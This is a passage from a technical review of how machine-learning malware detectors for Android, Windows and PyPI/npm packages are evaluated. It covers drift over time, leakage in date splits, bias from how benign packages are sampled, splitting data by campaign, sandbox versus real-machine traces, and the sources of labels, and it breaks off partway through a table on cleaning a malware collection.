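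Unlike ROC-AUC, F1 depends on the threshold. If newer malware gets lower scores than older malware did, much of it may drop below the threshold while still scoring higher than most benign apps. Recall and F1 then fall sharply, but ROC-AUC stays fairly high because it measures only how well the detector ranks malware above benign apps. An operator could recover some of the lost recall by lowering the threshold, but this would cause more false alarms.

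F1 also depends on prevalence, which fell sharply in McNdroid. The dataset has 46,553 malicious and 32,578 benign apps from 2019, but only 760 malicious and 54,869 benign apps from 2024. If a detector caught 50% of the malware with an FPR of 2% in both years, its precision would still fall from 97% to 26%, and its F1 from 66 to 34.

So the fall in F1 probably overstates the effect of age. ROC-AUC probably understates it, because it covers every possible threshold, including ones that flag half of all benign apps. A detector with an ROC-AUC of 84 can still have very low recall at 1% FPR. Neither dataset's main results include recall at a fixed FPR for each year, which would be the most useful figure for an operator.

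The decline was also very uneven. LAMDA's average recall of 49.5% for 2016 and 2017 has a standard deviation of 31 points. Because the average covers only two years, that implies a recall of roughly 80% in 2016 and 20% in 2017. Haque and colleagues found that F1 then rose from 2019 to 2022 and dropped sharply again in 2024.

One likely reason is that old malware families came back. Nine of the ten most common families in McNdroid were already well established in 2013, when they made up 73% of the malware. Their share fell to 53% in 2016, 10% in 2017 and 6% in 2018, then rose to 24% in 2019. A detector that mainly recognises families from its training data will do better when those families are more common, however much time has passed. This can't be the whole explanation, because the share was only 5% in 2021, in the middle of the better years.

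The average for 2018–2025 can mislead because it gives 2025, for which LAMDA has only 23 malicious apps, the same weight as 2019, which has 41,585. Also, hardly anyone would use a detector for eleven years without retraining it.

The loss can be mild over shorter periods. *AsmRAG* (2026) split Windows malware by date and reported that the F1 of EMBER, a standard detector, fell from 0.948 to 0.905 between mid-2023 and late 2024. Kan and colleagues also found that Windows programs and PDF files changed less over time than Android apps. Android results are therefore a poor guide to how quickly a PyPI or npm detector will age.

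### How later information still gets in

A tester can put every item on the correct side of the cut-off and still give the detector information from the future, for example through the choice of features. Haque and colleagues built LAMDA's feature list from apps of all years, including the test years, and then dropped the features that varied little. A detector trained on apps from 2013 and 2014 therefore used a list that partly reflected apps from a decade later. Kamol and colleagues avoided this by building their list of code and permission features from the 2013 training apps alone. Nobody has measured how much using apps from the test years to choose features affected LAMDA's results.

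Choosing settings on later data also gives a detector later information. Montaruli and colleagues, for example, used the autumn releases to choose how many disguised copies to train on. Pendlebury and colleagues avoid this by splitting the training data by date as well. They train on the older part, choose the settings on the newer part, and don't use the test data until everything is fixed. A threshold can be chosen the same way.

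Splitting apps by the wrong date can hide a detector's decline. Android apps contain a creation date, which can be much earlier than the date when the app reached the public. An app with a creation date in 2016 that first appeared in 2018 would end up in a 2016 training set, although it wasn't available to train on until 2018. Chow and colleagues trained five detectors on apps from 2016 and tested them on apps from 2017 and 2018, first using creation dates and then the dates when AndroZoo found the apps. Performance looked stable with creation dates, but all five detectors declined through 2017 and the first half of 2018 with the more realistic AndroZoo dates. For a package, the right date is when the registry received the release, which may be well before a malware collection added it.

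A strict test trains the detector only on labels that existed at the cut-off date. If the cut-off is the end of 2022 and analysts identified some of December's malware only the following spring, a detector in use at the cut-off could not have learned from those labels. Language models raise a similar problem, because a model whose training text runs to 2024 may have learned from published reports about the malware in a 2023 test set.

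Near copies on both sides of the cut-off date also make the test easier. But attackers do republish old code, so removing all near copies would make the test harder than live use.

Differences in how apps are collected can distort the result even when a split has none of these faults. Chow and colleagues compared two Android datasets that covered 2014 to 2018 and met the *TESSERACT* constraints. Drebin's AUT, averaged over several cut-off dates, was 0.86 on one and 0.70 on the other. The apps came from the same years, so most of that difference must come from how researchers selected, dated and labelled them.

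## How the malware changed after the training data were collected

A date split shows that a detector lost recall, but not what changed in the packages. To describe the change, researchers compare the probability distributions underlying the old and new data.

### Kinds of distribution shift

Below, x stands for a package's features and y for its label, malicious or benign. *Transcending TRANSCEND* (Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2020) applies three standard categories of distribution shift to malware.

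Covariate shift is a change in P(x), or how often different features occur. When a new AI service becomes popular, for example, honest developers and attackers both upload more packages that connect to it. If the malicious share of those packages stays the same, only the mix of packages has changed. A detector can still do worse because its training data contained few such packages.

Label shift is a change in P(y), the prevalence of malware. For example, known malware fell from 0.29% to 0.24% of PyPI releases between autumn 2024 and spring 2025. Label shift alone affects a detector's precision but not its recall or false positive rate.

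Concept shift is a change in P(y | x), the probability that a package with given features is malicious. If attackers respond to npm 12 by no longer using install scripts while benign packages keep them, an install script will become much weaker evidence of malware. A detector trained on older packages will then give it too much weight.

Researchers use these names inconsistently. Barbero and colleagues follow the custom in security research and call all three kinds concept drift, because it can be extremely difficult to work out how much each contributed to a detector's errors. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2015) also uses the term for any change in the joint distribution P(x, y), which covers all three.

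For a fixed detector and threshold, recall depends only on P(x | malicious), the distribution of features among malicious packages. The detector flags some combinations of features, and its recall is the share of malicious packages that have one of those combinations. Apart from chance, recall can therefore fall only if the malicious packages in the test have different features. Likewise, the FPR can rise only if the benign packages have different features.

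Suppose a hypothetical feed has 10,000 releases, 100 of them malicious, and a detector flags every release that contains encoded text. Attackers then mostly stop encoding their text, and nothing else changes.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious releases with encoded text | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Benign releases with encoded text | 99 of 9,900 | 99 of 9,900 |
| Share of all releases with encoded text | 1.79% | 1.19% |
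| Malicious share of releases with encoded text | 45% | 17% |
| Recall | 80% | 20% |
| FPR | 1% | 1% |

Only the attackers changed their behavior, but both P(x) and P(y | x) have changed. A change in the malware is therefore usually both a covariate shift and a concept shift. It also produces the pattern that *MalGuard* found on PyPI and *LAMDA* found on Android, where recall fell sharply while the FPR hardly changed.

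*ADAPT* (Alam, Piplai and Rastogi, 2025) also concludes that malware changes more than benign software does. On two Android datasets, its detectors' average predicted probability was consistently lower for malware than for benign apps. This is weak evidence on its own, because a detector trained mostly on benign apps may be less confident about malware from the start.

### Three npm detectors that lost recall

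The npm comparison that Guo and colleagues presented in October 2026 at ASE, a software engineering conference, is the most detailed study of how package malware changed. They tested 11 detectors, some in several versions, on 6,420 malicious releases of 4,286 packages. The malware came from five research collections and public advisories. The advisories gave only names and version numbers, so the researchers recovered the code from mirrors, servers that copy the registry and often keep releases it has deleted. Experts then removed mislabelled packages. For benign data, the researchers used the latest versions of 7,288 popular packages.

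Guo and colleagues ran every detector with its default settings and compared its recall on malware from five periods: 249 malicious releases up to 2020, 817 from 2021, 1,596 from 2022, 1,704 from 2023 and 1,622 from 2024 and 2025. Unlike a date split, the test has no common cut-off between training and test data. Each detector had its own training data, and some of the malware in the test is older than the detector.

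Three of the detectors that learn from examples lost a lot of recall. One is the decision tree from SAP's tool. Ladisa, Ponta and colleagues introduced the tool in *On the Feasibility of Cross-Language Detection of Malicious Packages* (2023), and Montaruli and colleagues later extended it for PyPI.

Another is Cerebro, which Zhang, Huang and colleagues trained on 2,675 malicious and 7,391 benign packages from npm and PyPI in *Killing Two Birds with One Stone* (2023). It finds sensitive actions in the code, such as reading system information or sending data, and orders them as they would probably run. It then turns the sequence into a text description, which a fine-tuned language model classifies. The third, ProfMal (2025), builds a graph of what the package does, running the code to fill in calls that it can't work out from the source code alone.

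| Detector | Earlier recall | Later recall | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAP decision tree | 87.2% (2021) | 39.5% (2023) | 47.7 |
| ProfMal | 90.4% (2021) | 65.9% (2023) | 24.5 |
| Cerebro | 76.6% (2022) | 27.0% (2024–2025) | 49.6 |

If the releases are independent, the losses are far too large to be due to chance. At least one tool, IntelGuard, stayed above 91% from 2021 onward, so the malware had not become harder for every tool to detect.

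### From several calls to one command

Guo and colleagues counted the sensitive calls in each package's malicious code, meaning those that use the network, read files or system information, start other programs, or encode or encrypt data. The average fell from 12.5 in 2021 to 6.8 in 2023.

A typical malicious package from 2021 used separate JavaScript functions to read the computer's name, pack it into a message, and send it to the attacker. Newer packages often make a single call that starts a shell, the program that runs typed commands, and gives it a command to download and run the attacker's code. The instruction to connect to the network is now inside a text string that the shell interprets, so a detector that looks for JavaScript network functions, or for data being read and then sent, finds neither. It finds only the call that starts the shell, which many legitimate build scripts also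 make.

In 2024 and 2025, 12.6% of the malware made only one or two sensitive calls, up from 5.1% in 2021. About half of these packages imported only the module that starts other programs.

An attacker on PyPI similarly shortened Collored, a package that downloads and installs a trojan. *An Empirical Study of Malicious Code In PyPI Ecosystem* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports that version 0.0.3 had 26 lines of code, version 0.0.5 had 24 and version 0.0.7 had 17, although all three did the same thing.

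The SAP tree's results partly fit this account. The tree caught 79.3% of the malware that collected data and sent it out, but only 3.2% of the malware that collected data without sending it. Guo and colleagues attribute the difference to the combination of collecting and sending, which they say reveals the intent. However, none of the tree's features records which functions the code calls or in what order, so the tree can respond only to things that tend to accompany the combination, such as more text or a different mix of strings, or to a template that many attackers copied.

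Guo and colleagues also offer a more specific explanation for the tree's loss of recall. They argue that it had learned to treat encoded, random-looking text as a sign of malware, and that it failed when attackers moved to plain code. Their own figures do not support this well:

- Only 16.6% of the malware from 2021 used encoding to hide its code. The share was 5.3% in 2023, a drop of 11 points, while the tree's recall fell by 48.
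- The timing is also wrong. Most of the drop in encoding came by 2022, when the share was 2.9%, and it then rose slightly in 2023, the year in which the tree did so badly.
- The tree caught at most 26.6% of malware with disguised text strings. If it relied on signs of disguise, it should have done better on these packages than on plain ones.
- Two features meant to reveal suspicious or encoded text, the counts of dangerous words and of Base64 strings, were higher in benign packages than in malicious ones.

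The shorter code is a more plausible cause than the loss of encoding, but nobody has tested this. One test would be to check which features changed the tree's decisions between 2021 and 2023.

Malware became plainer on npm, but it is not clear that it did on PyPI. The share of npm malware using any technique to avoid detection fell from 37.8% in the years up to 2020 to 22.1% in 2024 and 2025. On PyPI, Montaruli and colleagues found disguised code in 66 of the 254 malicious releases (26%) that their two models caught in autumn 2024, and in 40 of the 92 (43%) that their final detector caught in spring 2025. Disguise was clearly common on PyPI in 2025, but the increase may come from the detector rather than the attackers, because the final detector had trained on disguised copies and used a stricter threshold.

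### Concept convergence and concept drift

Guo and colleagues conclude that "concept convergence" rather than concept drift caused the losses. By convergence they mean that malware became so simple that a detector's features no longer distinguish it from benign packages. They contrast this with the usual picture of drift, in which attackers invent more sophisticated ways to hide.

Under the standard definitions, convergence is a kind of drift. If malicious packages take on features that almost only benign ones used to have, a package with those features is more likely to be malicious than before, so P(y | x) has changed. Barbero and colleagues illustrate concept drift in the narrow sense with a case of convergence, a new malware family whose features make it indistinguishable from benign apps.

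The finding also shows the direction in which the malware changed, which affects how much retraining can help. If new malware has features that neither old malware nor benign packages had, a detector may miss it at first, but retraining on a few examples should restore recall without many false positives, because few benign packages have those features. If the new malware instead has the features of ordinary packages, retraining on the same feature set helps much less, because any threshold low enough to catch the malware will also flag the benign packages that look like it.

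ProfMal, a detector released in 2025, provides the best evidence for convergence. According to Guo and colleagues, it was trained on more recent malware than the SAP tree was. Yet it did much worse on malware from 2023 than on malware from 2021. Old training data are unlikely to explain this, since the 2023 malware appeared two years before ProfMal did, so the 2023 packages were probably harder to recognise.

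They may have been harder to detect for a different reason. In 1,362 of the 6,420 malicious releases (21%), the whole attack is a command in package.json, the file that describes an npm package. None of the JavaScript is malicious, so a graph of the code's behavior would contain little evidence of the attack. If these releases were more common in 2023, ProfMal's recall would have fallen because the attack was outside the code it analyses. Guo and colleagues do not report what share of each year's malicious releases were of this kind.

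Comparing the malicious packages with benign ones from each year would help settle the question, since the study counts sensitive calls only in malicious code. It would also help to test whether the SAP features still fail after retraining on malware from 2023. On PyPI, Montaruli and colleagues did retrain, with a larger set of features, and recovered about half of what their better model had lost, so much of the malware they had been missing was still distinguishable from benign packages.

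Guo and colleagues themselves treat Cerebro as a separate case. They attribute its drop in performance to training data that matched the malware of 2022 but became outdated, which is what most researchers mean by drift.

### Training data and test samples as rival explanations

The SAP tree was trained on only 102 malicious npm packages and 918 benign ones. Ladisa and colleagues started with 2,071 malicious npm packages from Backstabber's Knife Collection. Keeping only the latest version of each left 1,505, and keeping one package from each known campaign left 1,408. They then removed packages that matched another package on every feature, which left 102.

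The 1,408 packages therefore had only 102 different combinations of feature values. The tree cannot tell apart two packages with identical values, so it catches both or misses both. Guo and colleagues included the same collection among their five and removed only 262 duplicate entries from their data. A few heavily copied packages could therefore determine much of the tree's recall in a given year.

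The shared collection may also have inflated the starting figure of 87.2%. Ladisa and colleagues took their copy in October 2022, so it could include malware from 2021 but none from 2023. A test package would have been easy to catch if the training data contained the same package or one with the same feature values.

The tree's recall in cross-validation, 68.0%, may be a fairer starting point. From there, the drop to 39.5% is 28.5 points rather than 47.7. This correction is rough because the cross-validation used one copy of each distinct package, while the later test counted near copies separately. But it suggests that a large part of the reported loss may not be due to changes in the malware.

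Ladisa and colleagues also chose the tree's settings to maximize precision. Combined with so few training examples, this produced a detector that flags little except close matches to them. Its precision in the npm comparison was 99.9%, but its recall in any year depends on how many releases resemble those 102 packages. Recall even recovered somewhat in 2024 and 2025 without retraining.

The mix of malware evidently varied a great deal between periods. GENIE uses handwritten rules, so it has no training data to become outdated, and the researchers did not change the rules during the test. Its recall still ranged from 3.8% in one period to 72.2% in another, depending on how many of the attacks matched its rules.

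The yearly samples also contain only malware that somebody found and whose code a collection or mirror had kept. Different researchers and companies supplied samples for different years, using different methods. If security companies became better at finding short, plain malware around 2023, the known malware would look shorter and plainer even if attackers had changed nothing. Comparing the years within a single source would help to separate changes in malware from changes in detection, but Guo and colleagues report only the combined figures.

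### The location of malicious code on PyPI

Attackers can also move malicious code to a different file or function. In a PyPI package, code in `setup.py` runs at installation, code in `__init__.py` runs when a program imports the package, and code inside an ordinary function runs only if a program calls it.

The table compares the 2023 study of PyPI malware with the releases that Montaruli and colleagues caught in spring 2025.

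| Location of the malicious code | 2023 study | Spring 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| setup.py, or runs at installation | 580 (68.6%) | 35 (38.0%) |
| \_\_init\_\_.py, or runs on import | 161 (19.0%) | 19 (20.7%) |
| Other files, or runs when called | 105 (12.4%) | 38 (41.3%) |
| Total | 846 | 92 |

Montaruli and colleagues suggest that attackers are moving malicious code out of setup.py because security researchers and tools watch it. This would sharply lower the recall of detectors such as PyPI Check, which reads only setup.py. PyPI Check missed 23% of the malware in a 2023 test by Guo and colleagues, and it would have had no malicious code to find in 57 of the 92 releases from 2025.

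The two samples are not strictly comparable, because the 92 releases are only those that the detector caught at an FPR of 0.1%, out of 216 known malicious releases. Nobody has reported where the other 124 had their malicious code. The share of all 216 with malicious code in setup.py could be anywhere from 16%, if none of the 124 had it there, to 74% (159 of 216), if all of them did, and 74% would be higher than the share in 2023.

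The share of releases with malicious code in setup.py is still more likely than not to have fallen. For it to have stayed at 68.6%, about 113 of the 124 missed releases (91%) would need to have their malicious code in that file. That would be surprising, because the detector uses an install hook in setup.py as one of its features, which should make such releases easier to catch, so the 38% is, if anything, probably too high.

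The researchers also counted differently. The 2023 study sorted packages by when the code runs, while Montaruli and colleagues sorted them by file. The categories match fairly well for setup.py but less so for the others, because importing a package can also run code in files other than \_\_init\_\_.py.

The 92 releases include 22 campaigns, so a few prolific attackers could also shift the percentages considerably. The 2023 study collected its packages from public advisories and mirrors over a much longer period, and its 846 packages are fewer than half of the 2,035 in its PyPI collection.

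Other counts suggest that the share was not fixed at 68.6%. Ladisa and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which 56% of malicious packages ran their code during installation. In their own ten-day trial in autumn 2022, 58% of the malicious packages they found on PyPI used install hooks, compared with 81% on npm. Attackers on npm seem to have kept using them. In the comparison by Guo and colleagues, 72% of the malicious npm releases from all years used install scripts to attack, but those releases predate npm version 12.

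## How benchmark packages differ from the packages a registry receives

A detector can lose recall on live data even if attackers and developers have changed nothing since its training. Benchmarks contain the packages researchers could find and label with confidence, and those differ from what people usually upload.

### Popular packages as the benign class

The benign half of a benchmark usually consists of popular packages. *MalGuard* sampled 10,000 PyPI packages that were more than 90 days old and had more than 1,000 downloads. Guo and colleagues chose their 7,288 npm packages by monthly downloads. *MOLOT System Card* (Lopatkin, Mitrofanov and colleagues, 2026) describes a Positive Technologies detector for Python and JavaScript code. Its researchers started with the 4,000 most downloaded packages on PyPI and the 5,000 most downloaded on npm, and waited two months after a release before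 treating it as clean.

These rules keep malware out of the benign data, because the many users of a popular package would probably notice malware in it. They also exclude much of what a registry receives. Montaruli and colleagues recorded about 1,500 PyPI releases a day in autumn 2024, and any package that first appeared on one of those days was too new to meet a 90-day rule. *MalGuard* reports 31 false alarms from running its detector on new PyPI packages for five weeks. Of these, 25 were for demos that users had uploaded as tests and six were for pranks, such as a package that only displays messages about "Crazy Thursday". A benchmark of established packages contains few demos or pranks.

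Guo and colleagues defend their choice of popular packages partly by arguing that these are harder for a detector. Popular packages have more code, and more varied code, so they trigger more false alarms than random packages, and precision measured on them should be a conservative estimate. The researchers acknowledge that precision may differ on rarely downloaded packages.

Vu, Newman and Meyers (2022), in *A Benchmark Comparison of Python Malware Detection Approaches*, ran three rule-based tools, including the checks from PyPI's abandoned scanning pilot, on both kinds of package. The table gives average sizes and the share of packages with at least one alert.

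| | Malicious | Popular benign | Random benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packages | 168 | 1,430 | 986 |
| Python files per package | 8 | 115 | 17 |
| Lines of code per package | 1,358 | 31,647 | 2,810 |
| PyPI checks, setup.py only | 58.9% | 33.2% | 14.9% |
| PyPI checks, all Python files | 85.7% | 94.2% | 67.8% |
| OSS Detect Backdoor, setup.py only | 50.6% | 41.7% | 33.1% |
| Bandit4Mal, setup.py only | 66.7% | 79.5% | 70.2% |

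All three tools flagged popular packages more often than random ones, as Guo and colleagues would expect. Part of the reason is that popular packages are larger, and a rule has more chances to match in 30,000 lines than in 3,000. A benchmark of popular packages therefore probably overstates the false-positive rate for tools of this kind.

Trained classifiers face the opposite risk, because popular packages have 23 times as much code as the malware on average, while random packages have only about twice as much. A classifier trained on malware and popular packages can learn that small packages are suspicious, and then give high scores to small, harmless uploads. The detector built by Montaruli and colleagues includes line and word counts in its features, so it could learn this, but nobody has measured how much it did.

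Names can mislead a classifier in the same way. Lopatkin and colleagues rebuilt Cerebro, the language-model detector whose recall on npm later fell sharply. Its description of each package included file and function names, and it reached an F1 of 1.00 for JavaScript and 0.97 for Python on their validation data. When they removed the names and classified files separately, F1 fell to 0.95 and 0.89. Classifying files separately may account for some of the fall, but names did mislead the original model in one example. It gave a malicious package called tiktok_session_lite_sdk a 99.95% probability of being benign, mainly because "session" was common in the names of benign training files. The model retrained without names classified the package as malicious.

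Random packages would make a more realistic benign class, though it would include some undetected malware. Vu and colleagues estimated that if 2,000 of PyPI's 400,000 packages were undetected malware, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about five, with under a 2% chance of more than ten. Five mislabelled packages would barely affect the results for a tool that flags 15% of the sample, but at 1% FPR they could make up half of the ten false alarms allowed, so someone has to check the alerts by hand.

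Even a random sample of packages differs from the feed. It includes projects that nobody has updated for years, and it counts each project once, whereas the autumn feed had 2.5 releases per package. The closest match is a random sample of releases from a particular period. Montaruli and colleagues retrained on such data, but they required benign packages to have at least the feed's median popularity score, which may have excluded the less established half, or nearly half, of the feed's benign packages.

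### Finding out which class moved

A change in the benign packages can therefore lower recall at a 1% FPR even if the malware stays the same. Suppose a detector's scores are normally distributed within each class, with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for benign packages and 3.97 for malicious ones. One percent of benign packages score above 2.33, so that is the threshold for a 1% FPR. The malicious mean is 1.64 above the threshold, so recall is 95%.

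If malicious packages on the live feed score 1.15 lower, their mean is only 0.49 above the threshold and recall falls to 69%. Recall also falls to 69% if the malicious scores stay the same and benign packages on the feed score 1.15 higher. To keep the FPR at 1%, the tester then has to raise the threshold by 1.15, to 3.48, which again leaves the malicious mean 0.49 above it.

In this model, with d for the distance between the two means:

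recall at 1% FPR = Φ(d − 2.33)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is below z. Recall at 1% FPR depends only on the distance between the two classes, so it cannot show which class moved. Keeping the benchmark's threshold of 2.33 makes it possible to tell which one did.

| Change on the live feed | Recall at 1% FPR, threshold reset | Recall, old threshold | FPR, old threshold |
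|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 95% | 1% |
| Malicious scores 1.15 lower | 69% | 69% | 1% |
| Benign scores 1.15 higher | 69% | 95% | 12% |
| Each class moves half as far | 69% | 86% | 4% |
| Both classes score 1.15 lower | 95% | 69% | 0.03% |

Running the detector on live data at its benchmark threshold, and measuring both recall and FPR, shows which packages' scores have changed. If recall falls and the FPR stays the same, the malware's scores have changed. If recall stays the same and the FPR rises, the benign packages' scores have changed. If both fall, the detector is scoring all packages lower, and lowering the threshold may be enough to restore recall.

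At a fixed threshold, each measure depends on only one class, so the rule holds whether or not the distributions are normal. Assuming normal distributions affects only the numbers.

The two kinds of shift would affect an operator differently. Under a benign shift, the detector would still recognise the malware, but nobody would have time to read all the alerts. At the autumn 2024 rate of uploads to PyPI, an FPR of 12% instead of 1% means about 180 false alarms a day instead of 15. Correcting a benign shift also requires adding ordinary uploads to the training data, which are far easier to obtain than new malware.

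The benign half of the test needs little data and no malicious samples. Among 300 random releases from the feed, a detector with a 1% FPR should flag about three and one with a 12% FPR about 36, so a single day's uploads are enough to tell them apart. Someone has to read the alerts to make sure that none is real malware.

The rule shows which class moved but not why. To check whether the benchmark's age caused a shift in the benign class, the tester can score ordinary uploads from the months when researchers collected the benchmark, most of which are still on the registry. If the FPR is already 12% on those, the cause is how the researchers chose the benign packages. This check is harder for malware because registries delete it.

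The fall in recall from 95% to 68% on PyPI could come from a shift in either the benign or the malicious packages, but the company test by Montaruli and colleagues gives a rough idea of how large a benign shift could be. The threshold for a 10% FPR on the feed flagged only 2.9% of the company's established releases. If scores are normally distributed, the two sets of benign packages differ by about 0.6 standard deviations. A benign shift of that size would lower recall at 1% FPR from 95% to about 85%, a little over a third of the loss. This is probably an overestimate for MalwareBench, whose benign packages include some new releases. The company test also used the retrained detector, not the original.

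Two other trials each ran one detector on both a benchmark and live packages, and neither found a higher FPR on the live ones. *MalGuard*'s best model had a precision of 99.6% and a recall of 98.4% on the benchmark, which implies an FPR of about 0.4%. On 64,348 new PyPI packages, it raised 31 false alarms, an FPR of about 0.05%. Evidently, not every detector flags small, new packages as suspicious. But the researchers didn't count the malware that the detector missed, so malicious and benign packages may both have scored lower in live use, causing a loss of recall that the trial didn't measure.

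Lopatkin and colleagues ran MOLOT for two months on the 2,672 packages that developers at their company requested. It flagged 9.24% of them, and reviewers found that all the flagged packages were benign. On the public part of the MOLOT benchmark, the precision and recall figures imply 37 false alarms among 400 benign packages, or 9.25%. The match is partly luck, since the benchmark figure has a margin of error of about three percentage points, but the rates should be similar because developers mostly request the sort of established package that the benchmark contains. The trial is therefore weak evidence about the false-positive rate on everything that PyPI and npm receive. It also can't be used to estimate recall, because it turned up no malware.

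### Campaigns on both sides of a random split

Benchmarks can also make malware look easier to catch than it is, because a random split usually puts copies from one campaign in both the training and test data.

Guo and colleagues measured how much code repeats in npm malware. Two scanning tools flagged suspicious locations, and a language model extracted the malicious code around each one, along with the definitions and function calls needed to understand it. Of the 17,285 extracts, 5,699 were distinct. The researchers had already removed duplicate entries from the dataset, so ordinary deduplication does not eliminate this repetition.

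The figures don't directly measure how many packages are copies. One package can yield several extracts, and some repeats are successive versions of the same package. But two extracts that differ only in the attacker's server address would probably count as different.

In a random split, a test package with even one or two copies elsewhere in the dataset will probably have a copy in the training data. If 80% of the data is used for training, the chance is 80% with one copy and 96% with two.

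Suppose that 80% of the test malware has a copy in the training data and the detector catches all of it, but that it catches only 75% of the malware from new campaigns. Recall on the random split is:

0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 75% = 95%

On a live feed where only 20% of the malware comes from campaigns the detector has seen, recall is:

0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 75% = 80%

Under the diagnostic rule, this would count as a shift in the malware, because the live malware scores lower than the benchmark malware. But new campaigns are no harder to detect in live use than they were in the benchmark. The scores differ because the random split contained fewer new campaigns.

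To split by campaign, the tester keeps all copies together:

1. Extract the malicious code from each package and strip out what attackers change between copies, such as package names, server addresses, comments and spacing.
2. Group packages whose remaining code is the same or nearly the same, along with all releases of any one package. If A matches B and B matches C, all three belong to one group.
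3. Assign whole groups, at random, to the training or test data.
4. Report recall per campaign as well as per release, and calculate margins of error by resampling campaigns.

Comparing whole packages in the first step would be a mistake because attackers often copy a legitimate package and add a few lines. Two unrelated attacks can therefore look almost identical if both copied the same library. The similarity threshold for counting two pieces of code as "nearly the same" is a judgement, so the test is worth repeating with a stricter and a looser threshold.

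Lopatkin and colleagues calculated margins of error for individual files by resampling whole packages. Files from one package tend to share an author or a campaign, so treating them as independent would have made the margins too narrow.

Benign packages also need to be split carefully between training and test data. If releases of the same project appear in both, the detector is tested on code nearly identical to code it has already learned is benign, and the measured false positive rate (FPR) will be too low.

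A campaign can also continue past the cut-off of a date split. *CASHEWS* (Noirot Ferrand, Adei and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case. The first wave of the Shai-Hulud campaign reached more than 1,150 npm packages in September 2025, and a second wave reached 796 more ten weeks later. If the cut-off fell between the two waves, recall would depend heavily on whether the detector recognised one attack. It is best to report recall separately for campaigns that appear in the training data and for new ones, so that readers can weight the two to match the live feed.

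### Windows malware in sandboxes and on real machines

The clearest measurement of a gap not caused by ageing comes from Windows. *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (Kaya, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studied detectors that classify a program by its trace, a list of the actions it takes when it runs, such as creating files, starting processes and changing system settings. Researchers usually both collect traces and test their detectors in a sandbox, an isolated environment for running suspicious programs, but a security product has to judge traces from the customer's own computer.

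Kaya and colleagues used about a million traces that a security company recorded on real machines in more than 100 countries between January and July 2018. The traces came from some 900 malicious and 25,000 benign programs. The company's product recorded only programs that its earlier filters, such as lists of known malware, could not classify. For comparison, the researchers gathered sandbox traces of about 150,000 programs from the same era. They trained only on programs first seen before April 1, 2018 and tested on later ones. The table gives the best recall among three types of model.

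| Training traces | Test traces | Recall at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Sandbox | 95% |
| Sandbox | Real machines | 17% |
| Real machines | Real machines | 49% |

Age can't explain these differences, because all three tests used the same cut-off date and the detector scored 95% in the sandbox test. The loss appeared as soon as the detector was tested on real machines.

The figures for real machines are, if anything, too high, because the researchers had too little malware for a separate validation set and averaged the 20 models that did best on the test data itself. When they picked the models that did best in the sandbox, as a developer without traces from real machines would have to, recall on real machines was 11%.

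Much of the loss came from which programs reached the detector. Malware that fits no known family made up 24% of the malicious programs on real machines but only 5% of those in the sandbox test, and it is hard to recognise. Kaya and colleagues resampled the sandbox malware so that it had the same mix of families as the malware on real machines. Recall on sandbox traces fell from 93% to 63%. (The starting point is slightly below 95% because this experiment used the models that did best on real machines.)

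Only the malware changed in that experiment. The detector, sandbox and benign programs were the same, so the threshold for 1% FPR was too. The 30-point difference therefore comes entirely from selection, because the earlier filters had already removed the easy malware samples. Matching by family may understate the effect, since the samples that get past the filters could also be the harder members of each family.

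The benign programs on real machines were also harder to classify. Updates for Microsoft's antivirus software made up nearly 8% of them, while the sandbox test set contained only two such updates. These updates change sensitive parts of the system, as malware does, and the detector trained on real traces gave them about two and a half times the average score for benign programs.

A further experiment suggests that malicious and benign traces from real machines both differ from sandbox traces. The researchers added a filter that rejects traces unlike the training data and set it to reject 10% of the sandbox traces. It rejected 53% of the malicious traces from real machines and 39% of the benign ones. In earlier work on ageing detectors, such filters had rejected mostly malware, so a large rise in rejected benign traces may indicate that the data come from a different source, not just a later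 date.

The remaining loss, from 63% to 17%, came largely from the sandboxes. In one sandbox, a file belonging to a particular web browser appeared in the traces of 9% of the programs, all malicious. On real machines the same file was rare and never appeared with malware. The detectors also learned to treat very short traces as malicious, because some malware stops when it detects a sandbox. On a customer's computer that malware keeps running, so its trace is no longer very short.

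Training on real traces avoids those false clues, yet recall reached only 49%, partly because the training set had too few malicious programs (about 500). In one experiment, recall was 35% with a quarter of the real traces, 41% with half and 46% with all of them. Kaya and colleagues doubt that more data alone would close the gap, because the programs are harder to classify and behave differently from one machine to another.

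Most package detectors analyze code without running it, so sandbox clues don't affect them, but earlier filters do. If a company first blocks known malware and runs GuardDog, a classifier placed after those filters receives only the packages they let through, and its recall should be measured on those packages. Low recall at that stage doesn't necessarily mean poor protection overall. If the earlier filters stop 95% of all malware and the classifier catches 49% of the rest, the whole system catches about 97.5%.

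## Checking the labels of the training and test data

Recall also depends on who decided that the test packages were malicious, and how. Some harmless packages are labeled malicious, and some malware is labeled benign. This label noise can make a detector look better or worse than it is, and it can create a gap in recall between a benchmark and a live test if their labels came from different sources.

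### Where the labels come from

Most malicious labels for packages come from a registry's decision to remove a package. Advisory databases such as OSV list malicious packages by name and version. Twinkle, an AI agent that wrote a guest post on its owner's security blog, downloaded OSV's records in May 2026 and found by keyword search that about 214,000 of the 219,000 npm entries and 12,000 of the 20,000 PyPI entries concerned malicious packages rather than ordinary security flaws. Many of the malicious-package entries cover packages that the registry had already removed. An advisory and a removal are therefore often the same evidence, and finding both does not confirm the label twice.

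Maintainers sometimes remove their own packages from PyPI, as Montaruli and colleagues mention, so a removal does not always mean malware. Even a correct malware report can lead to wrong labels if the tester applies it to a whole project instead of the affected releases. A single attack on an established library like litellm could then add years of harmless releases to the malicious class.

App stores have the same problem. *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026) points out that Google can remove an app for a violation, such as spam, that no antivirus program would flag.

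For Android and Windows software, researchers more often count how many antivirus programs flag a file. Expert review can correct the errors of the other sources, but it is slow, and reviewers can miss malicious code in places they don't examine.

### What reviewers removed from a collection of npm malware

Guo and colleagues published detailed counts from cleaning the npm malware they used to compare detectors. They started with 5,004 releases from five research collections and 4,547 that they found through advisories and recovered from mirrors.

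| Step | Releases removed | Releases left |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | – | 9,551 |
| Duplicate entries | 262 | 9,289 |
| Empty placeholders | 1,502 | 7,787 |
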